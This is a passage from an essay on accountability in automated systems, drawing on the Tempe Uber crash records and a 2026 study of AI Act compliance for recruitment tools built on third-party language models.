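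Relying on logs alone can also shift blame towards the operator. In Tempe, a camera recorded where Vasquez was looking, and a streaming company had a record of what her phone was playing. Finding out which managers at Uber understood the risk of having one operator per car would require meeting notes, e-mails and risk assessments. An organisation that records every click its reviewers make should therefore keep equally good records of who set their targets.

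Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to find out what the maker of a recruitment tool needs to know to comply with the AI Act. If the tool contains another company's language model, the maker is still responsible for the tool's compliance but may not be able to learn enough about the model to demonstrate it. The employer knows even less, and the rejected applicant less still. A buyer can reduce this problem by requiring access to test results and notice of model changes in the contract, though a small company may lack the bargaining power to get either.
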